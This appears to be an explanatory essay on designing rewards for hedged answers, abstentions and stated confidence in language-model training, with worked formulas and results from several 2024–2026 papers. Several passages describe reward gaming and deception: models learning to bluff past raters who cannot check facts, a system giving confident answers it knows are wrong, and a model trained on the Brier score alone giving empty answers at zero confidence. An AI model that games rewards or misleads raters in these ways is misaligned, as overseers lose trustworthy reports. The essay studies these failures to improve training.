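# How to reward hedged answers when the rater cannot check them

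## Why a rater who cannot check an answer struggles to price doubt

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to give answers people want. Much of this second stage relies on raters, who may be paid contractors or other AI models. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The usual name for this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when AI models supply the feedback.

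Comparing two answers suits matters of taste. Lambert opens *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question no answer key could settle. But developers also use comparisons for questions of fact, where a right answer exists and the rater may not know it. The rater must still decide how much credit to give an "I think" or an "I don't know". The model learns to bluff if raters reward doubt too little, and to hedge on things it gets right every time if they reward it too much.

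Suppose a user asks a model what year a small Moravian town received its market charter. The model's best answer is 1358, and its best answers to questions like this are right six times in ten. The rater has no source to consult and would find 1385 just as plausible. What score should the rater give "It was 1358", and what score should they give "I think it was 1358, but I'm not sure"?

### How comparisons become a score

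*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, and each pair records only which answer the contractor ranked higher. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model altered to give any answer a single numerical score.

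The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning contests into scores. It puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives from it the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

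loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. Scoring the chosen answer one point higher than the other raises its chance to 73% and cuts the loss to 0.31.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result, so no particular score means "wrong" or "no better than silence". Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of answers their contractors had written.

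The difference in scores measures how often raters choose one answer over another. If they choose the plain "It was 1358" over the hedged version 70 times in 100, the best-fitting scores put the plain version ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, which is the penalty for adding "I'm not sure". A rater with no source will choose the same way whether the answer is right or wrong, so the penalty is the same for a question the model nearly always gets right as for one on which it is guessing. The reward model may learn that raters forgive hedges on questions that look hard. But questions that look hard to a rater aren't always hard for the model, and these comparisons only contain information about how hard a question looks to raters.

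In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman complained that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers is better but gives no useful signal of how much better, or how much more correct, it is. Labelers also often lack the information to verify a statement, so they approve "what's convincing, what sounds right".

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps it from chasing odd quirks of the score. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of answers to one question (64 in that work) and gives each an "advantage":

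advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model produces four answers to the charter question, and the reward model scores them without anyone looking up the charter. It gives the two plain answers 1.0 each, a hedged one 0.4 and an "I don't know" −0.8. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.73, so the advantage is +0.82 for each plain answer, 0 for the hedge and −1.63 for the "I don't know". The update therefore pushes the model towards plain assertion and away from "I don't know".

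The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so the same "I don't know" can be rewarded or penalized depending on the other answers in its group. *RePO* (2025) points out a related weakness: if every answer in the group has the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A scrupulous rater who gives all four answers the same mark because they can check none of them therefore leaves the model as likely to bluff as before.

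### Where raters run out of knowledge

Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip items outside their expertise. This keeps out bad labels but also removes many of the questions on which a model most needs to learn to express doubt. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time on the remaining items, and usually only one of them reviewed each comparison, to save money.

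Obscure facts are the mildest case, since a search may settle them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 online workers, who could use the web, check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the five or so who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. The workers could choose "Can't confidently assess", but they were asked to avoid it and it counted as an error in the analysis, so they had little to gain from admitting doubt, like a model on a test that counts only correct answers.

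Even experts often misjudge the claims they check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. The specialists had proposed the reports' questions themselves, in fields where they had published. Among the claims, the researchers hid some with known answers, four out of five of which contained a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so they must have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors. Checking one such claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds. When experts instead audited verdicts and evidence from AI agents over four rounds, accuracy rose to 90.9%, which suggests that the specialists had lacked time and evidence more than competence.

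A forecast cannot be checked until the outcome is known, so a rater who must score it earlier can judge only how well it reads. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for predictions about real events, stores each prediction and adds the label and reward after the event's resolution date. *Future-as-Label* (2026) contrasts forecasting with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer during training.

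The problem may also grow. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between a model and its overseer widens. One of their examples of misalignment is a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong.

A rater who cannot check the answers must still choose between them, and relies on what is visible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may favour a longer answer, or a confident one that is wrong. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* says that reward models put too much weight on length and agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness, partly because of gaps in annotators' knowledge. The reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) also preferred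 wrong answers stated without hedging to hedged wrong answers.

### Four ways to answer the same question

| Response | Example | Could an answer key mark it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | "The town received its charter in 1358." | Yes |
| Hedge | "I think it was 1358, but I'm not sure." | Yes |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | No, and the user can see that it gives no answer |
| Vague answer | "The charter dates from the medieval period, when many towns gained such rights." | Hardly, though it looks like an answer |

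People draw the line between a hedge and an abstention in different places. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats abstention as a spectrum that includes merely expressing uncertainty. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that answer physics questions about videos, uses a narrower rule under which a model that hedges but still commits to an answer has answered. The narrower rule suits reward design better because a reward can depend on whether "I think it was 1358" is true, while "I don't know" contains no answer to judge.

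Vagueness is harder to pin down. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) describes strategic vagueness as a way to steer the reader and avoid accountability without making falsifiable claims, and gives "many factors could be involved" as a typical phrase. For example, when InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to their own instructions to reward "epistemic humility".

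That reply is full of doubt, but a vague answer can also sound brisk. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which trained a classifier to spot evasive replies by politicians, reports an example from 2006. Asked whether there was a specific target for reducing violence, the politician answered, "Enough for the Government to succeed." The classifier mistook this for a clear reply. Counting words like "perhaps" would not have caught it either, because the answer contains none.

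### Calibration, and the gap between truth and label

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) explains that when a calibrated model assigns 90% to its answers, 90% of them are correct. For the charter, a calibrated model would state 60% confidence.

Nobody can judge calibration from a single answer. If the charter does date from 1358, that does not make 60% confidence too low. So even a rater who could check the town archive could not tell from this one reply whether the stated doubt was sound. Scoring formulas deal with this by rewarding honest confidence on average over many questions.

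Calibration alone is also an easy test to pass. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust. Honest hedging has to rise and fall with the model's chance of being wrong. Recent models do this only slightly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, someone judging by the hedges alone would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

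Write p for the true probability that an answer is right, which is 0.6 for the charter. Write q for the probability that the label says "right", the label being whatever verdict the reward uses. If a rater passes right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, then

q = p·a + (1 − p)·b

An accurate answer key has a = 1 and b = 0, so q equals p. A rater who judges both right and wrong answers correctly three times in four has a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, which makes q for the charter 0.55. If the rater with no source passes 80% of dates that sound plausible, a and b are both 0.8, and q is 0.8 whether p is 0.6 or 0.1. The model's reward depends on q, so with this rater it would earn as much from an invented date as from a correct one, provided that both sounded plausible.

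### Two decisions for the designer

Whoever designs the reward has to decide what each outcome earns and who determines which outcome occurred. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for rating honesty on a five-point scale. A confident and entirely wrong answer gets 1, an unconfident and entirely wrong one gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. These scores are sensible, but the rater must also judge whether the model's confidence "aligns with response correctness", and the rater of the charter question cannot tell whether the answer is correct. Of these three scores, they can confidently give only the 3 for "I don't know".

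Raters can misclassify replies even when they have an answer key. Sadi and colleagues gave two raters a key and a rubric that counts a reply as an abstention if it only asks for the missing detail. The raters agreed on correctness for 92.5% of the factual replies they both scored. Yet both had marked many requests for detail as incorrect, including all 19 in the shared portion, and an audit before the analysis reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. If the original labels had been used to set a reward, asking "which town do you mean?" would usually have earned the same as a false answer, no matter how many points the designer had assigned to abstaining.

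## Setting point values for answering, hedging and abstaining

We assume for now that every label is accurate, so q equals p. The designer then only has to decide how many points a plain assertion, a hedge and an abstention each earn. If some labels were wrong, the thresholds below would apply to q instead of p.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (May 2024) describes how the company's models should behave and guides the people who label its training data. It ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It also suggests that a model say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess and "I think" when its leading guess could easily be wrong.

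The worked examples don't always follow the ranking. One asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of 32 characters that a model can hardly produce unless it has memorized it. OpenAI gives a tick to a reply that admits doubt and recommends a tool, a cross to "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash, and three crosses to the wrong hash on its own. But on a hard competition math problem, "This question is too hard for me" gets the same single cross as a confident wrong solution, even though the ranking puts the wrong solution two places lower. A reply that tries several approaches and then admits failure gets only a warning sign, so OpenAI apparently also cared whether the model had tried.

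The idea of rewarding doubt at the right moments is older. In his April 2023 talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Schulman (2023) argued that imitating human-written examples would not stop models from making things up. According to The Decoder, his reason was that examples can show a model how to express uncertainty, but it takes reinforcement learning to teach it when. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from errors such as a wrong medication dosage. The 2024 version also asked for more careful hedging where mistakes could do serious harm. A ranking cannot reflect these stakes, because the order of the five outcomes is the same for a dosage as for a trivia question.

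### Why a ranking leaves behaviour open

Suppose a designer turns the ranking into points: 1 for a confident right answer, 0.5 for a hedged right one, 0 for no answer, −0.5 for a hedged wrong answer and −2 for a confident wrong one. On average, the model then earns

plain assertion: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

hedge: 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

abstention: 0

Abstaining has the highest expected score when p is below 0.5, hedging when p is between 0.5 and 0.75, and asserting when p is above 0.75. For the charter, p = 0.6, so the best reply is "I think it was 1358."

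If a confident wrong answer loses 1 point instead of 2, the ranking still holds, but a plain assertion now earns 2p − 1 on average, exactly twice what a hedge earns. An assertion therefore scores higher than a hedge whenever a hedge scores higher than silence.

| True probability p | Assertion, if wrong costs 2 | Assertion, if wrong costs 1 | Hedge | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
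| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

With the lower penalty, hedging is not the single best choice at any value of p. A model that learned these point values well would answer "1358" without hedging, even though it gets this kind of question wrong four times in ten.

If developers give raters the ranking and collect comparisons, the gaps between the resulting scores will depend on how often the raters make mistakes, without anyone having decided whether the model should ever say "I think".

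### When a hedge can be the best reply

The general condition is short. Let a confident answer earn R if right and −W if wrong, a hedged answer r if right and −w if wrong, and an abstention 0, with R > r > 0 and W > w > 0 as the ranking requires. A hedge beats an abstention when p·r > (1 − p)·w, or

p/(1 − p) > w/r

An assertion beats a hedge when the extra reward outweighs the extra risk:

p/(1 − p) > (W − w)/(R − r)

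There is room for hedging only if the hedge overtakes silence before the assertion overtakes the hedge, so w/r must be smaller than (W − w)/(R − r). Multiplying out gives

w/W < r/R

Adding "I think" has to cut the penalty for being wrong by a larger share than it cuts the reward for being right. When a confident wrong answer loses 2 points, the hedge cuts the penalty by three quarters and the reward by half, so hedging scores best over a wide range of confidence levels. When a confident wrong answer loses only 1 point, the hedge halves both, and that range shrinks to a single confidence level.

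A designer can also choose the thresholds first and calculate the penalties from them. If the model should hedge between p = h and p = a, then w = r·h/(1 − h) and W = w + (R − r)·a/(1 − a). For hedging between 0.3 and 0.9, with R = 1 and r = 0.5, a hedged wrong answer should lose about 0.21 points and a confident wrong one about 4.7. The second penalty is harsher than most people would guess from the ranking. Changing r doesn't move the two thresholds, but it does change how many points the model loses by choosing the wrong option. At p = 0.95, needless hedging loses 0.25 points if r is 0.5 but only 0.05 if r is 0.9, a difference that could easily be lost in training noise.

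Rewarding abstention also narrows the range of confidence in which hedging is the best choice. If a confident wrong answer still scores −2 but the reward for "I don't know" rises from 0 to 0.2, hedging is best only when confidence is between 0.7 and 0.75. At a reward of 0.25, hedging is never best. The threshold for a plain assertion stays at 0.75 in both cases. At these point values, a designer who raises the reward for abstaining to discourage bluffing will therefore eliminate all the hedged answers before reducing the confident ones.

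### Abstention bonuses and their thresholds

Much of the research leaves out the hedge and works with three outcomes. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −k and an abstention b, answering beats abstaining when

p > (k + b)/(1 + k)

If wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and a model should guess however unsure it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models work this way, and that developers who optimize for the tests get models that bluff. They prove that abstaining is never optimal under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of earning the point.

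"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade every reply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains invented facts.

If two models each know 70 answers out of 100 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, the one that abstains on the remaining 30 scores 70. The one that guesses scores 76 on average, with 24 false answers, and ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few tests for invented facts will help much as long as the main tests reward guessing.

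*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). Setting k = t/(1 − t) and b = 0 in the formula above gives a threshold of t, as intended. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper mistakenly prints 2 for t = 0.75, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) With t = 0.75, the guessing model above falls from 76 points to 4, while the other keeps its 70.

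Some human exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that models should be told the threshold. When it is hidden, a model that answers more often does best under mild penalties, one that abstains more often does best under severe penalties, and only a model that is always right does best under both. Stating the threshold lets a single model do best at every threshold by answering exactly when p exceeds t, which they call behavioural calibration. For the charter, such a model would give the date at t = 0.5 and decline at t = 0.75.

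Designers can get the same threshold by raising the bonus instead of the penalty. With +1 for right, −1 for wrong and a bonus of b, the threshold is (1 + b)/2, so a bonus of 0.5 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3. Both schemes rank replies the same way by average reward, but training that rescales rewards within small groups can treat a bonus differently from a penalty.

### What happened when researchers trained with a bonus

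*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) suggested a reward that favours uncertain replies over false ones, to change how a model responds by default to unfamiliar questions. The best-known recent version is in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared it with a binary reward that also gave −1 to abstentions. *TruthRL* trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets.

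For the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents to consult, the results on CRAG were as follows.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by about 20 points. That trade is worthwhile unless the penalty for a wrong answer is very small. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the others gave false answers nearly every time. Its accuracy on grade-school math word problems was slightly higher than before training.

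Wei and colleagues also tried other values for abstaining. With −0.5, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong. With +0.5, it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. They conclude that zero gives the best balance, but they score models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with nothing for abstentions, which is exactly what a value of zero trains for. If the evaluation also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would lead by about two points. Training results can't determine which value is right, because that depends on how much a wrong answer harms the people who use the model.

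Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the bonus more widely. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option, and kept the scores for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and "I don't know" replies.

| Points for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / "I don't know" | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / "I don't know" |
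|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points mean little, but Granite's shift from answering everything to answering nothing is far larger than that. The threshold rule explains much of it. Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions. A model that couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones would give itself a 47% chance on each, so it would answer everything while the threshold was below 47% and nothing once it was above. Granite comes close to this, though at a bonus of zero it could still pick out some of the questions it would get right, since it answered 21 in every hundred and got 15 of those right. Qwen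 was more accurate before training, and the share of questions it answered fell gradually.

Jha and colleagues recommend "moderate" bonuses from about −0.25 to 0.3. At the top of that range Granite gives no answers at all, so a bonus that works for one model may not work for another.

Results were worse on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, so the bonus had almost nothing to reinforce, and after training it still never abstained. The researchers then tried fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning, on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". The resulting model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues point out that this is half as many wrong answers as the original model gave. But the model trained by reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong, so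 the added fine-tuning lost 31 points of right answers to avoid 8 points of wrong ones, which looks like a poor trade-off. Random relabelling teaches a model to output "I don't know" regardless of whether it could answer correctly.

### How group scoring can push a model into silence

The threshold rule assumes that the model maximizes its average reward. GRPO scores each reply relative to the rest of its group, so it doesn't quite train the model to do that.

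Suppose a group of eight replies to a hard question contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. If wrong answers earn −1 and abstentions 0, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.9 leaves these advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards.

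In a group of two, the size of the bonus makes no difference as long as it is between −1 and 1. An abstention gains one unit if the other reply is wrong and loses one if it is right, so the break-even point is always p = 0.5. In larger groups, the size matters only when the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, blame this for a failure they call the "abstention trap". They found that early in training, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions outnumber the other groups that affect abstention. These groups all train the model to abstain before it has learned how much it could get right. Once it abstains every time, all advantages are zero, so training can't teach it to answer again. Wei and colleagues had singled out the same groups, and took the rise of abstention within them as a sign that their reward was working.

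Both could be right, depending on how many such groups the training data produces. The trap was also somewhat less severe than its name suggests, since the models abstained often but not always. When Gao and colleagues applied the ternary reward to Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the Llama model ended up abstaining on 53.6% of them and a Qwen model on 83.0%.

One fix makes the reward depend on the whole group of replies to a question. If at least one reply is right, the question is treated as one the model can answer, so right answers earn +1, while abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. Training has two stages. In the first, part of the data uses a plain binary reward, under which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions give no training signal, so the model can first learn which questions it can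 answer. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward on all the data.

| Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL produces 7.8 points more right answers than the ternary reward, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. So it is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it is better as long as the penalty is less than 3.4 times the credit. Gao and colleagues report a single reliability score, and KARL has the best score on all four of their question sets with this model, but the ternary reward might still be safer for a medical product.

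KARL's test for knowledge may also be too loose. A question that the model gets right one time in ten has a 57% chance of producing at least one right answer in eight tries. KARL then penalizes abstaining as heavily as a false answer, although a user who asks once will get a false answer nine times in ten. The results don't suggest that the model started guessing freely. When it answered on Natural Questions, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 75% under the ternary reward. But the rule no longer corresponds to a fixed probability of being right, and its cut-off changes with the number of tries in the group.

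Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object instead that the ternary reward sets the threshold at 0.5 however hard the question is. They estimate p as the share of right answers among the replies in the group that attempted one. Ideally, they would set the reward for abstaining at 1 − 2p, which is +1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds.

Adding 1 − 2p directly to the reward for abstaining also changes the advantages of the other replies, because all replies in a group share one average and one standard deviation. In a group with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the estimate p is 0.2, so abstentions earn 0.6 instead of 0. The advantage of the right answer then drops from 1.98 to 1.34, on a question where right answers are already rare. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 points. They instead compute the usual advantages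 from the ternary reward first, then add 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions.

This protects the right answers, but it doesn't remove the fixed threshold. The adjustment is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it, so it strengthens the push on each side of the same threshold. It also doesn't help with the trap. When a group has no right answer, the estimate is zero and abstentions get a full extra point of advantage, whereas KARL's first stage deliberately weakens that push. The evidence is also thin. TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, little better than chance, and each result comes from a single training run on 656 questions.

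### Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

A developer could also train only for accuracy, let the model answer everything, and withhold answers when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Anyone could then change the threshold after training, setting it higher for a hospital than for a quiz.

In the table for Natural Questions, the model trained with a binary reward was right on 56.3% of questions and wrong on 43.7%. To match KARL, such a filter would have to catch 62% of the model's wrong answers while blocking no more than 24% of its right ones. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the score would have to rank a random right answer above a random wrong one about 76% of the time. The figure for the hedges that Sadi and colleagues studied was only 56%, so a filter that looks for "I think" would fail. The filter would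 need a better signal, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

Wei and colleagues sampled several replies from Llama to each CRAG question and took the majority answer. Before any training, taking more samples led to fewer wrong answers, more right ones and more abstentions. After training for accuracy alone, the majority answer was hardly ever "I don't know", and with many samples it could be wrong more often than the untrained model's.

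That counts against voting, but much less against filtering. A vote can return "I don't know" only if many of the samples do, and accuracy training had eliminated such replies. A filter withholds an answer when the samples disagree, so it can work even if none of them is "I don't know". The main comparisons in *TruthRL*, *KARL* and *TIAR* show that a bonus beats other kinds of training, but they all omit accuracy training with a good filter, so they don't settle whether a bonus beats that too. Trained abstention clearly takes less compute to run, since the model decides in one reply.

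### What a bonus doesn't teach

Even when a model has learned the threshold perfectly, its answers leave out most of its information about its own reliability. With a threshold of 0.5, it earns the same reward for correctly stating the charter's date without hedging at p = 0.6 as for correctly naming the capital of France without hedging at p = 0.99, so it has no incentive to word the two differently. Beginning the first answer with "I think" earns nothing extra, because the usual label is only "right" or "wrong".

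Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme of right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy". It has no category for degrees of doubt, or for partial answers such as "sometime in autumn" when a model can give the season of a birthday but not the date.

Adding a hedge that earns points lets the model express one more level of doubt, provided that w/W stays below r/R. Each further level needs its own pair of points and its own band. The alternative is to ask the model the same question at several stated thresholds. If it gives the charter's date at 0.5 and declines at 0.75, its chance of being right should lie between the two. Averaging the penalties over all possible thresholds leads to a scoring rule that rewards the model for stating the probability itself.

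## Scoring stated confidence with proper scoring rules

Suppose the model states its confidence, c, along with its answer, as in "1358, confidence 60%." The designer has to choose how many points a right answer and a wrong answer earn at each value of c. We still assume that the labels are accurate.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into points. It is proper if a forecaster whose true probability is p can do no better on average than to state p, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It gives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The average score is

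−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

Both sides expand to 2pc − c² − p. On the right, only the first term depends on c, and it is highest when c = p. For the charter, a stated confidence of 0.6 scores −0.24 on average, and 0.9 scores −0.33.

The log score gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The derivative of its average with respect to c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is positive below c = p and negative above it. The average therefore peaks at c = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. The two rules differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 0.98 points under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score, which has no lower limit.

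Some natural formulas fail the test. If the penalty is the distance between c and the outcome, the model loses 0.48 on average by stating 0.6 for the charter, but only 0.40 by claiming certainty.

### Averaging over thresholds

The Brier score also follows from the abstention thresholds of the previous section. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train a small Qwen model on the thresholds directly. They drew a threshold t at random for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt and applied the t/(1 − t) penalty. This failed because how often the model declined barely changed with t, and it declined problems even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

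They then had the model answer every question and state c, and worked out what it would have earned at each threshold if it had answered whenever c was at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which is the bonus that puts the threshold at t. The thresholds above c make up a share 1 − c of the total, and the bonus over them averages c. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 therefore gives

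right answer: c + c(1 − c) = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c + c(1 − c) = −c²

This is the Brier score plus one point for being right.

Averaging the t/(1 − t) penalties themselves gives a different rule, which scores a right answer c and a wrong one c + ln(1 − c). Both rules are strictly proper. The version with +1 and −1 gives less weight to strict thresholds, so its penalty for a confident error stays bounded, while the other rule's penalty grows without limit as c approaches 1. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give users who want near-certainty.

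### Why calibration alone rewards wrong answers

Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot control the weather, a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the Brier score alone, it can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating no confidence in it. "The town received its charter in 1999, confidence 0%" is perfectly calibrated and scores 0, while the honest "1358, confidence 60%" scores −0.24 on average. Even an honest answer with 95% confidence scores slightly lower on average than the deliberate error.

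In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) continued training a model already trained for accuracy, using the Brier score as the only reward. The model gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero on every test set.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds one point for a right answer, which gives the same formula as Wu and colleagues' average. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

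p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model scores best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true probability. The honest reply about the charter now scores 0.36 on average, and the deliberate error still scores 0.

For this to work, a right answer must earn at least one point on top of the Brier score. If it earned only half a point, the expected reward would be p² − 0.5p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model would then do better to answer any question in that range wrongly on purpose.

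### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. They used GRPO but did not divide by the standard deviation, partly so that badly misjudged confidence would keep its weight in training.

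The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers, sorted by stated confidence. The ranking column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
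| None, only a prompt | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 66% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the binary reward had a calibration error close to 0.37, which is what a model would have if it were right 63% of the time and always claimed certainty. RLCR removed most of that error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other question sets, RLCR's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, only slightly better than the classifier, though the classifier needs a second model of the same size. After training on mathematics, RLCR and the classifier tied on calibration, but the classifier ranked answers better.

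The RLCR prompt also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. With the same prompt, the binary-reward model's calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis still reached 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with an abstention bonus of half a point for "I don't know", then told it never to abstain and to state its confidence. Its calibration error was still 0.31, which fits the earlier argument that a bonus teaches a single threshold.

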